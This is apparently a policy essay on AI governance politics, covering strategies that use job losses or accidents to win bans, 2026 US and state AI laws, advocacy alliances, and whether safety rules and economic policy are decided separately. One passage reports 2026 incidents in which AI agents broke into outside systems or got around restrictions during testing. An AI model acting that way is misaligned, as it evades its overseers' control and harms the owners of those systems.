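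The long-run benefits that are supposed to excuse the harm from automation do not justify using job losses to win a ban on more advanced AI, because the ban would give up many of those benefits. The strategy also needs workers to suffer, which a firm that automates does not usually want. Sterri and Skjelbred write that measures which soften the harm might prevent mobilisation, and they list labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income among the policies that advocates might have to oppose. Vredenburgh similarly objects that a regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope of an accident would be using the victims as a mere means to help other people.

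Cappelen and colleagues say that their proposal does not support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. This is mostly fair, but they say in their original paper that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licences before release, because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. The important moral difference is between using a harm that happens anyway and opposing measures that would reduce it. For example, campaigners can organise displaced workers without opposing unemployment benefits for them.

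Rapid automation could also make other dangers worse. It could leave more skilled people unemployed and willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarian governments to power, and raise tensions between countries. Authoritarian governments would make the international cooperation that a ban requires less likely. Sterri and Skjelbred do not deny these risks, but they argue that slowing automation would be worse, because developers could continue their research while deployment was banned. When the ban collapsed, much more powerful models would enter the economy at once.

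That is a good objection to a complete ban on deployment, but not to compensation such as wage insurance or a basic income, which leaves companies free to release their models. Sterri and Skjelbred also say that it is hard to build a coalition against AI before workers face a clear threat. The 2026 campaigns against data centres suggest that people can organise against part of the industry while unemployment is low, although few of the campaigners were defending jobs.

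The strategy also requires enough disruption to alarm workers but not enough to cause chaos. Sterri and Skjelbred think this balance may not be hard to find, since businesses have adopted AI slowly and could speed up. But advocates don't control how fast firms adopt AI, and a shock large enough to unite workers across countries may also be large enough to bring an authoritarian party to power.

Sterri and Skjelbred do not solve the problem of lost credibility. Workers would hardly trust a movement that had encouraged their dismissal, so the paper suggests that some advocates speed up automation while others befriend the unions. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether this could work without becoming public, and they made secrecy even harder by publishing the idea openly in a journal.

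Their last worry is that the backlash will come after the dangerous models do. They answer that AI development needs enormous investment, so companies must release profitable products along the way, and these will probably automate many jobs before any model threatens humanity. But a product can make money by helping employees without replacing them, and investors have paid for years of development in expectation of later profits. The incidents of 2026 also happened while American unemployment was near 4%. Their answer therefore fails for models that could do severe harm short of threatening human survival, though it may still hold for models that could threaten it.

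Even a successful ban could hinder safety research. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that labour movements would allow alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, while stopping research that makes the systems more capable. But they note that alignment techniques helped turn language models into commercial products, so a union that wanted to stop job losses would have good reason to distrust both kinds of research.

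Cappelen and colleagues add that AI becomes harder to remove as more of the economy depends on it. This is less of a problem for a ban on better systems that leaves existing ones in place. But wide use also makes AI companies richer and governments more dependent on them, so the automation that angers workers would also strengthen the workers' opponents.

Most of these objections apply to hastening automation or opposing help for its victims. Advocates could avoid them with a more modest strategy of preparing to work with people who lose their jobs anyway. That strategy still depends on the doubtful steps by which job loss would lead to a ban on research.

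### Would gradual job losses prevent a movement?

Sterri and Skjelbred want automation to be fast because they think gradual displacement would prevent workers from organising. New industries would have time to create jobs, and governments could calm discontent with small concessions. Workers who lost their jobs one at a time might also blame themselves for not learning new skills, instead of seeing a common cause.

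The American labour market so far fits this description fairly well. The young people who have missed out on junior jobs mostly cannot tell whether AI was responsible, and they have formed no large movement. Vredenburgh describes a similar problem with dangers that build up slowly. Banks cut their cash reserves for years before the financial crisis, but this did not lead to stricter rules because the banks could still borrow from one another when they ran short. She suggests monitoring how fragile such systems have become, as central banks now do with stress tests, instead of waiting for a trigger.

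However, the longer history of automation suggests that slow change did not prevent workers from organising. Leicht connects the power loom and the Luddites to the later rise of trade unions, socialist politics and eventually Britain's Labour Party, which took almost a century to form. He also connects the industrial automation of the 1910s and 1920s to the New Deal. Slow change may have given workers time to build lasting institutions, but those institutions mostly won better pay, shorter hours and social insurance. A strong labour movement may therefore exist alongside gradual displacement without bringing about a ban on AI research.

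### What followed the incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents broke into outside computer systems or got around restrictions during testing or training. AI clearly caused these incidents, as the accident proposal requires. But they did far less damage than the disasters that have changed policy on other technologies, and better containment looked like an obvious remedy.

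The companies responded first. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, AP reported, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. These decisions took effect much faster than a law could have, but the companies could reverse them without anyone's approval.

The White House accord followed on 29 September. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers. Companies agree to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including whether the models access other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no common auditor or testing method, so two companies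 could both comply after audits of very different quality.

Basu (2026) sums up the terms of Trump's AI "constitution" as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At the ceremony, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also used the occasion to back more data centres (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*).

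Even this may not be entirely due to the incidents. Trump had already signed an executive order on 2 June letting the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if their developers agreed. Fortune (2026) reported that he had postponed an earlier ceremony because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The government was therefore moving reluctantly towards voluntary review before the July attack.

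In 2026, economic and local grievances led to binding local limits on data centres and a stop on new permits in Texas, but these measures do not require anyone to test a model. The incidents directed attention to testing and control, the right subject for frontier safety, but nobody can enforce the resulting commitments in court.

This comparison does not prove that accidents are the weaker political force, because a federal safety law has to get past many more veto points than a local ballot measure. The incidents were also recent, whereas some towns had been fighting data centres for much longer. The new Congress's votes on audits and incident reports will be a fairer test.

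### Workers, developers or neither

Safety advocates have to decide whom to work with before that vote. In his essay on AI and labour politics, Leicht says they can join the workers and firms that AI threatens, join the people building AI, or avoid both.

Workers and firms threatened by AI offer numbers and organisation that safety advocates lack. A union has members in many electoral districts, staff who know legislators, and a reason to want slower AI development. Small businesses that expect to lose customers to AI could bring in conservatives whom unions cannot reach.

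The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it less than two weeks after signing two bills on the union's central concern, protecting performers from unauthorised digital copies of themselves. Safety advocates face this risk in any such alliance, because a government can satisfy the larger partner separately. Leicht adds that advocates who join a campaign against automation will struggle to present safety rules to pro-technology officials as good for progress.

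An alliance with developers makes most sense for people who want the benefits of advanced AI and disagree with the industry mainly about how to reach them safely. Leicht thinks this describes much of the safety movement. Developers understand the technology, have access to the administration, can make changes without legislation, and can tell legislators that an audit is affordable. One such alliance in 2026 is Public First, a campaign network backed mainly by Anthropic and its chief executive. But voters and legislators who have turned against AI companies may turn against the companies' allies too. This risk is greater now that Democrats who campaigned against the industry are about to control Congress.

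Advocates who avoid both camps can offer the same proposal to everyone. This approach suits a measure such as incident reporting, which has little effect on jobs and will need Republican votes in the Senate. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump only to publish the framework behind the June order, a modest request that neither a union nor a developer had an obvious reason to oppose. The letter thanked the administration for its efforts and described its signatories as advocates for the American public and for innovation.

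Leicht sees two weaknesses in this approach. A policy that helps neither side win may remain nobody's priority, and quiet agreement among experts will not be enough to pass expensive measures such as a long pause. The approach is also fragile, because one safety group that takes a side can make all the others look partisan.

The best choice therefore depends on what advocates want to pass. Avoiding both camps or working with willing developers looks sufficient to pass reporting and audit requirements, and a fight over jobs could lose Republican votes. It is hard to see how a pause that would reduce investment could win enough support without workers whose jobs AI threatens.

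### The dispute over a mass movement

A larger ambition is to build a popular movement for AI safety itself, which Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* would do more harm than good. Movements hold together around simple, stable demands, but the useful demands on AI keep changing. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, its central demand would now be unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. People can't see whether the risk of an AI catastrophe has fallen, so an AI safety movement has no similar measure to guide it.

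Leicht expects other causes to take over such a movement. Many of its members would join because they dislike technology companies or worry about jobs, inequality or the environment, and politicians could satisfy them with rules that do nothing about advanced models. He also fears that organised campaigns would discredit existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, partly because they believed public opposition to it was genuine. If well-funded safety groups had visibly organised that opposition, he argues, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as artificial. Research on environmental protest suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones if the public sees them as clearly separate, but shared funders make that separation difficult in AI safety.

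Leicht would prefer narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency. He takes as his model Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Artists could similarly organise around copyright, and employees around working conditions. In an exchange under a reader's comment, *Interesting post but I think it can be easily misunderstood*, he says he objects to building democratic engagement with AI strategically, but not to the engagement itself.

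Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* replies that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. This argument is persuasive for costly measures, and Leicht's own doubts about quiet expert agreement support it. But the people who join may not want the same things. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, residents protesting against data centres and researchers writing about superhuman AI.

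Others think that better communication could close this gap, but they disagree about the message. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that most people and policymakers have never heard of the danger of extinction, so campaigners should tell them plainly. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits the three-person team at his organisation, ControlAI, with persuading over a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures in public. But it argues that extinction is the wrong message for a mass audience. It cites a five-country survey of more than 10,000 people in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as campaigners talked more about existential risk. This does not show that their message caused the fall, but it suggests that repetition alone is not enough.

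The best reply to Leicht is that a popular movement against parts of the AI industry now exists, whether or not safety advocates wanted one. His warning about artificial support has less force when residents have already organised themselves, and advocates who stay away leave others to decide what the movement asks for. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends guiding this movement without lecturing people. When residents object to a data centre, for example, safety advocates should not begin by correcting their facts, because they would sound indifferent to the real complaint, which is how companies treat the town.

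A movement could also avoid the problem of changing demands by asking for an institution instead of a technical limit. "An independent regulator must test these models" is short enough for a placard, and the regulator could revise its tests as the technology changed. Leicht's worry about other causes taking over is harder to answer. Most people who fought a data centre in 2026 wanted to protect their surroundings or their electricity bills, and they may stop campaigning once they have won.

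## Whether safety rules and economic policy can be decided separately

An alliance between safety advocates and workers combines safety rules and economic policy in one campaign. Whether a government should also decide them together depends on whether its choice on one changes the value of its options on the other.

Let *V*(*a*, *c*) be the total value of choosing safety rule *a* and economic policy *c*. The two are fully separable if the gain from switching from one safety rule to another,

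*V*(*a*₁, *c*) − *V*(*a*₀, *c*),

is the same for every *c*. Two ministries that never spoke could then each pick their own best policy and arrive at the best combination. The looser test used so far asks only that the best choice stays the same. A rule worth 10 under one economic policy and 4 under another fails the strict test but passes the looser one, since the government should adopt it either way.

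Two policies can depend on each other through their effects, their instruments or their politics. They are separable in effects if each works equally well regardless of what the government does about the other. For example, a laboratory test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon gives the same result whether or not displaced workers receive wage insurance. Policies are separable in instruments if the government has a tool for each goal that has little effect on the other goal. They are separable in politics if adopting one does not change the other's chance of passing and lasting.

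Wage insurance and AI safety audits have separate effects and use different policy instruments, but they may still be linked politically, because workers who feel protected may be less willing to elect a party that would repeal the audits. Pre-release tests of AI models and tax relief for firms that adopt AI could instead be linked in their effects but politically separate. Different committees and lobbies deal with them, so neither policy need affect the other's chances of passing. But the tax relief makes the tests more valuable, because an undetected fault in a model can do more damage when more firms have connected it to their payrolls and machinery.

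### Audits and compensation in numbers

Suppose audits are worth 10 if they survive the next change of government. They have a 50% chance of surviving without compensation for workers and an 80% chance with it. Apart from its effect on the audits, compensation has a net value of −2.

| | No compensation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | −2 |
| Audits | 5 (50% of 10) | 6 (80% of 10, minus 2) |

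A finance ministry that judges compensation alone sees a net cost of 2 and rejects it. The government is left with audits worth 5, when it could have had a pair of policies worth 6. In general, compensation is worth adding when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *A* > *k*,

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of survival without and with compensation, *A* is the value of audits that survive and *k* is the net cost of compensation. Here 0.3 × 10 is 3, which is more than 2. If compensation raised the chance of survival only to 65%, the gain would be 1.5 and the ministry would be right to reject it. The result therefore depends entirely on an assumption about politics, since the audits themselves work equally well in both columns.

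The compensation decision also depends on the audit decision more than the reverse. Audits add 5 without compensation and 8 with it, so a safety regulator could recommend them without knowing anything about economic policy. The finance ministry does need to know whether there will be audits, because compensation loses 2 without them and gains 1 with them.

### Tinbergen's rule and specialist regulators

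The best-known argument for deciding the two separately comes from the economist Jan Tinbergen, who showed in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952) that a government with several independent targets generally needs at least as many independent instruments. With one instrument and two targets, it can hit both only by luck. For instance, a limit on data centres that is right for electricity bills is unlikely to be the right limit for slowing the development of dangerous models.

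Tinbergen's rule concerns how many instruments a government needs, not whether it can set each one separately. Suppose a government wants 10 more units of safety and 6 more units of income for workers. Each unit of auditing adds 2 to safety, each unit of wage insurance adds 3 to income, and neither affects the other target. The government then needs five units of auditing and two of insurance, and two agencies could choose those amounts without coordinating.

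Suppose the government replaces the audits with a pause in AI development, which adds 2 to safety each month but takes 1 from workers' income. A five-month pause adds the same 10 to safety and costs workers 5, so wage insurance has to supply 11 instead of 6, or about 3.7 units. Two instruments are still enough, but the finance ministry has to know the length of the pause before it can set the amount of insurance. If it can't afford 3.7 units, the government has to shorten the pause or let workers lose income.

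The history of aviation and nuclear regulation provides a more practical argument for separation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft is safe without considering how the decision will affect pilots' wages. American experience also suggests that the same agency should not both promote an industry and regulate its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The FAA had a similar double role until 1996, when Congress removed its duty to promote aviation after the crash of a ValuJet airliner.

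Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants AI regulation to follow the FAA's example. In a June 2026 essay, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes, he proposes that qualified outsiders test the largest models and that the government block the release of any that fail. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. A regulator could run all four tests without expertise in labour economics.

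Specialisation does not by itself make a regulator independent. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Economic arguments also tend to return to safety regulation. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

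Separation should also protect safety rules from partisan swings. If a new tax and the model tests are in different laws, a party that campaigned against the tax can repeal it and leave the tests in place. Fixed terms for a regulator's members add to this protection, though less in the United States than they used to. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, years before Hanson's term was due to end.

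### California's separate bills

In September 2026 California passed safety measures and worker protections as separate laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria and procedures for recognising auditors with expertise in the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence (CIO Dive). Three weeks later he signed several laws to protect workers from AI (CBS News, *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*). One of them, SB 947, stops employers from relying on software alone to fire someone.

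Senator Jerry McNerney wrote both SB 813 and SB 947, so he could coordinate them without combining them into one bill. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he defended SB 813 purely as protection against dangerous AI.

SB 813 had broader support than SB 947. It passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the Senate by 37 to 0. SB 947 passed the Assembly by 53 to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Unions and nurses supported SB 947, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills*, written from the opponents' side, describes the Assembly vote as party-line. A bill combining the two would probably still have passed in California,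 where Democrats hold large majorities, but it would have given Republicans a reason to vote against audits.

Events the previous year are better evidence that keeping safety rules separate from economic policy can save a safety law. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which lets companies and the public report critical safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and penalizes developers that do not comply (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Two weeks later he vetoed an earlier version of the bill on firing decisions. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he called it "overly broad" and objected that it would burden businesses that used even the most innocuous tools. McNerney then introduced a narrower bill, which became SB 947.

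If the two 2025 bills had been combined, Newsom would have had to sign both parts or neither. He would have signed the joint bill only if he valued the safety law more than he disliked the firing rules. Combining a popular measure with an unpopular one can therefore help the unpopular one pass, but it puts the popular one at risk.

SB 813 may also have passed easily because it demands so little. It states that no developer has to hire a recognised auditor or undergo an audit. The June 2026 draft would have gone further by creating a seven-member safety commission, with one member representing workers' interests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that technology trade associations opposed that draft. The final law has no commission, and labour organisations are only one of many groups that the agency may consult.

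### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois is a stronger test because its law is compulsory. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to pay for an independent audit every year. Developers must also report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that only five senators and no House members voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

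*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the catastrophic risks the law covers are mass casualties or property damage from weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. These risks do not include mass unemployment, so a legislature can pass compulsory audits with bipartisan support and without offering workers anything in return.

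But the audits are fairly weak. They check whether a company follows its own plan, and Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do that perfectly and still release something dangerous. TechNet, an industry group, made nearly the opposite complaint, that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

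The audits also haven't started. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a plan and undergo audits begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the worked example, compensation affects only whether audits survive. Illinois passed its audit requirement without compensation, but it is too early to know whether the requirement will last.

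### Audits and pauses

Audits have small, mixed economic effects. Compulsory audits slightly favour the richest companies. If an audit costs $10 million a year, it takes 2% of revenue from a developer at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold, but 0.02% from one with $50 billion. Audits could also speed up automation. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that outside audits could ease some of the worries businesses have about AI. A business that trusts a model more may replace staff with it sooner. These effects don't change which tests an auditor should run.

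A pause in developing new models would have much larger economic effects. Like a ban on research, it would not help workers replaced by existing models, and electricians would lose work on data centres.

The best length for a pause also depends on economic policy, even if voters would tolerate any length. Suppose the first month of a pause is worth 10, because researchers can use it for the most urgent safety work, and the following months are worth 8, 6, 4 and 2. If each month costs the economy 5, the government should stop after three months, because the fourth is worth only 4. If economic policy reduces that cost to 3, for example by finding the electricians other work, the fourth month becomes worthwhile.

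In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht is more hopeful about a coordinated slowdown than about a pause. A slowdown would spread the same loss over a longer period and give workers and investors more time to adjust, but the government would still have to plan for that loss.

### Data-centre moratoriums

In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state with a moratorium on large data centres. Her executive order stops new permits for one year for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more, while officials write environmental standards. She cited rising utility bills and pressure on natural resources (Reuters, *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). The order is part of a wider plan to reconsider tax incentives for developers and make them contribute to grid upgrades (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center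 Politics*, 2026). It is therefore economic and environmental policy, and it does not address the testing of AI models.

The moratorium will hardly affect the danger from those models either. Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, told Higgins that data centres would move to states with friendlier rules (*In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*). The operator Digital Realty made a similar prediction to Reuters. Both have a commercial interest, but they are probably right that a company refused a permit in New York will look elsewhere. If it builds in Virginia instead, New York would lose the jobs and tax revenue, and a model trained there would be just as dangerous to New Yorkers as one trained in New York.

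The federal bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez would use a moratorium for a different purpose. According to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*, it would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Technology companies that now benefit from the absence of federal rules would then need Congress to pass some.

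This link could easily work against safety, because the companies would want the weakest law that would end the moratorium. Residents who don't want a data centre nearby would have a reason to oppose any safety law, since passing one would let construction resume. People who support the moratorium for different reasons would then oppose each other just when Congress was ready to act. A moratorium that ended on a fixed date would avoid this, though it would put less pressure on the companies.

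Moratoriums can also be short-lived. Mondaq's article reports that developers have challenged several in court and that some local governments have since withdrawn or replaced theirs. A state can reasonably decide on a moratorium together with its electricity, water and tax policies, and address model safety in a separate law. A national moratorium large enough to slow the training of new models would need the same joint planning as a pause.

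### Limits on AI at work

Some workplace limits on AI have little to do with either job losses or safety. California's SB 947, for example, has the worthwhile but different aim of protecting workers from careless decisions. From July 2027, an employer that relies mainly on software to dismiss or discipline someone must have a person check the decision against other evidence and tell the employee about it, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The employer can still replace a whole department with AI if a person confirms each dismissal.

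SB 951, another law Newsom signed that day, could influence safety rules more, even though it does not mention them. When AI or other automation wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff, the employer's notice must give the number of workers, their occupations, the type of technology and the tasks it is taking over. The notice must state at the top, "This notice is for a technology displacement." The state will publish summaries of these notices starting in 2027.

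California will therefore have an official count of jobs lost to automation, which voters, reporters and legislators have so far lacked. If the count is high, people may blame AI companies more, and Congress may face more pressure to regulate them. The count will be far from complete, because employers can give another reason for a layoff and the law does not cover young people whom a firm never hired.

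Governments that set stricter limits to protect jobs could end up controlling AI models. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht expects many professions to lobby for laws that reserve their work for humans. He doubts these laws can last, because companies will offer, for example, something very close to legal advice at a much lower price. To protect lawyers, a government would have to stop chatbots from giving such advice, and then stop people from using open models, which anyone can download and run. So it would be deciding what models may do and who may publish them, which are also central questions in frontier safety.

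Safety rules and economic policy can use the same tools for different goals. A bar association would want models to refuse questions about contracts, while a safety regulator would want them to refuse questions about pathogens. If one agency had to enforce both, it could spend most of its time on contracts, because it would hear more complaints from lawyers than from people at risk from a future pandemic.

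### Shares in AI companies

Government ownership of shares in AI companies has attracted unusually varied supporters. Senator Sanders proposes a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock, paid in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and eventually pay dividends, and the government could use its votes and board seats to block decisions it thought harmful, according to News Times' *AI job loss scare looms over American politics* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have suggested versions of the idea. Trump said in June that if Americans can benefit from AI's success, "they're going to like it better".

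A public fund with a stake in AI companies could insure workers against job losses, though it would not prevent them. If AI companies grow rich by replacing workers, the fund would pay out most when workers need it most. The insurance fails if the profits go elsewhere, for instance to chip designers or to the firms that use AI. Leicht argues in ChinaTalk that a fund broad enough to cover every possible winner would amount to a stake in the whole stock market, and that a higher corporate income tax would achieve the same result more simply.

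The objection on safety grounds is that a government with shares in AI companies loses money when it regulates them. In the earlier example, a rule that lowered the value of a $2 trillion company by 1% cost its shareholders $20 billion. If the government owned half the company, it would lose $10 billion of that. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has warned against nationalising AI companies, and News Times points to the conflict of interest when a government regulates an industry it invests in. Voters who received dividends from the fund would also have a reason to dislike strict rules.

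Some of this conflict exists already, because governments tax profits. At the federal rate of 21%, a rule that reduces a company's taxable profit by $1 billion costs the treasury $210 million. A government that also owned half the company would lose half of the remaining $790 million as well, for a total of $605 million, nearly three times as much. Leicht adds that, unlike an ordinary profits tax, revenue that depends on a few AI developers gives officials a motive to favour those developers over their competitors and customers.

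Research on other industries supports the worry that a government would regulate an AI company less strictly if it owned a stake in it. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) found that publicly owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States broke environmental rules more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalise them. The finding may not fully apply to a federal stake in an AI company, because most of the public owners are local governments and provide services that regulators are reluctant to disrupt.

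One argument for government ownership of AI companies is that it gives a government control that regulation does not. A government with enough shareholder votes could stop a dangerous release without going to court or finding 60 votes in the Senate for a new law. Its board members could also see test results that the company would not give to a regulator. But this power would belong to whoever runs the government. An administration that refuses to slow AI by law would probably not use its shares to do so, and one that wanted to slow AI might hesitate to reduce the value of a fund that pays voters.

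A government could separate the management of its shares from regulation. Norway owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, and in 2004 it moved responsibility for offshore safety from the directorate that manages its oil resources to an independent agency. A government could also take a golden share, which gives it a veto over certain decisions without a large claim on profits, as the United States did with U.S. Steel in 2025. A golden share would remove most of the financial conflict, but politicians would still hold the veto, and Leicht opposes golden shares in AI companies too.

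### What a specialist body can decide

A specialist body is best suited to decisions whose best answer does not depend on economic policy, such as which tests a model must take, who is qualified to run them, what counts as an incident and how quickly a company must report it. SB 813 follows this pattern. The legislature settled the principle that a company may pay its own auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result, and told the agency to set the technical criteria and keep them up to date.

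Elected politicians should decide on general pauses, national moratoriums and public ownership, because these decisions determine who gains and who loses. An expert in biological weapons may know better than a senator how much a pause would reduce the danger, but is no better at judging how much unemployment in Ohio that reduction would justify.

It is harder to decide who should hold the power to block a model's release. When a regulator blocks one model, one company loses some months of sales, and a specialist can reasonably make that decision. But if every developer's next model failed the same test, the regulator would have paused the whole industry without anyone having voted for it. Congress could let the regulator block any model immediately but require a congressional vote if the blocks together stopped all new frontier releases for more than, say, 90 days. Members would have to decide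 beforehand whether the blocks stay in force if they fail to agree, since the side that preferred the default would have little reason to compromise.

### One bill or two

Policies that depend on each other can still be in separate bills. McGuire argues that the United States must address safety, the sharing of AI's gains and competition with China at the same time, because failure on any one would be catastrophic. That is a good reason to plan them together, but also a reason not to let all three depend on a single vote.

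A joint bill can have a lower expected value than an audit bill alone, even if audits and compensation together would be better once adopted. In the worked example, audits are worth 5 alone and 6 with compensation. Suppose the audit bill has an 80% chance of passing, while the joint bill has a 60% chance because it attracts the opponents of both policies. The audit bill then has an expected value of 4 (80% of 5), and the joint bill 3.6 (60% of 6). The joint bill is the better choice only if its chance of passing is more than five-sixths of the audit bill's.

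Holding two votes could do better than passing a joint bill or an audit bill alone. Suppose Congress votes on audits first, with an 80% chance of passing them, and then has a 50% chance of adding compensation. If both policies together are worth 6 and audits alone are worth 5, the expected value is 0.8 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5), or 4.4. Congressional procedure also favours two bills, since compensation could pass through budget reconciliation while a joint bill would need 60 Senate votes. The Cato Institute expects broad AI legislation to stall under divided government but sees room for agreement on narrower subjects, which is another reason to keep an audit bill narrow.

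When legislators vote on audits and compensation separately, the second vote may never happen. Those who support audits in exchange for compensation have to trust their partners to keep the bargain after the audits have passed. A joint bill removes the need for trust, so unions and other groups that have been disappointed before may insist on one.

A conditional law is a compromise. The June draft of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, so the legislature could vote on each bill separately without ending up with SB 813 alone. Congress could similarly pass compensation that starts only if audits do. In the example, this avoids the loss of 2 from funding compensation when there are no audits to protect. Starting audits only if compensation starts would risk losing audits that are worth 5 by themselves. But workers' representatives have the most reason to demand that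 condition, since it is the only one that guarantees them anything.

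## Whether compensating those who lose makes AI governance easier

The worked example of audits and compensation assumed that helping workers makes audits more likely to survive a change of government. This is one form of the consent argument, that people will accept both AI and moderate rules for it if they share in the gains or get help when they lose. Without that help, they may demand blunt bans or elect a government that discards the rules.

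McGuire argues that unless policy spreads the gains, the backlash will overwhelm "any effort to maintain a permissive innovation environment". That prediction concerns the technology rather than its governance, since a permissive environment may have no safety rules at all. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, reports that President Trump made a similar connection in June 2026, saying that AI companies would discuss "giving back" to the public and that this would make it "very popular". If payments make AI popular, a president who opposes regulation may find it easier to avoid regulating AI. So evidence that compensation makes people accept AI does not show that compensation makes them accept rules for it.

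The moral case for compensation doesn't depend on its political effects. An accountant who loses her career to a change that benefits most people has a claim to help even if she never votes and has no influence over legislation. Compensation designed to win political support would go to people who could swing an election or block a bill, and they may not be the ones who lost most.

The political argument also depends on more steps. The money has to reach the people who lost, they have to notice it and give the government credit, and this has to change how they vote. Past compensation programmes for trade and climate policy have failed at different steps.

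### Trade: help that reached few workers

The political scientist John Ruggie named the trade version of the argument "embedded liberalism" in a 1982 article on the economic order after the Second World War. Western governments agreed to lower trade barriers, but each kept the freedom to protect its own citizens from the effects, for instance through unemployment insurance and public spending. Ruggie describes this bargain between governments but does not measure whether voters would have rejected open trade without it.

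The economist Dani Rodrik found in *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (1998) that, across more than 100 countries, governments spent a larger share of output where trade was larger relative to the economy. The link was strongest where export and import prices were least stable, which suggests that public spending insures people against shocks from abroad. Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg proposed a different explanation the same year, which was that small countries trade more and also have relatively large governments because fewer people share the fixed cost of running a state. Rodrik's main measure of spending leaves out cash benefits, so his results are little evidence about payments to people who lose their jobs.

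Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to offer retraining and extra income support to workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It did very little for the places that Chinese imports hit after 1990. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labour markets with different exposure to those imports. For each additional $1,000 of exposure per worker, annual wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult. Total government payments rose by about $58 per resident, and only 23 cents of that came from Trade Adjustment Assistance. Disability benefits rose by more than 30 times as much, which suggests that many people got help only by leaving the labour force.

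Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi then looked at elections in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020). To separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of local economic problems, they used the growth of China's exports to other rich countries. Places more exposed to this competition became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress and shifted towards the Republican candidate for president. Moderate Democrats lost ground to conservative Republicans in mostly white counties, and to more liberal Democrats in counties where minorities were the majority. These shifts happened when compensation was tiny, but that does not show that more compensation would have prevented them.

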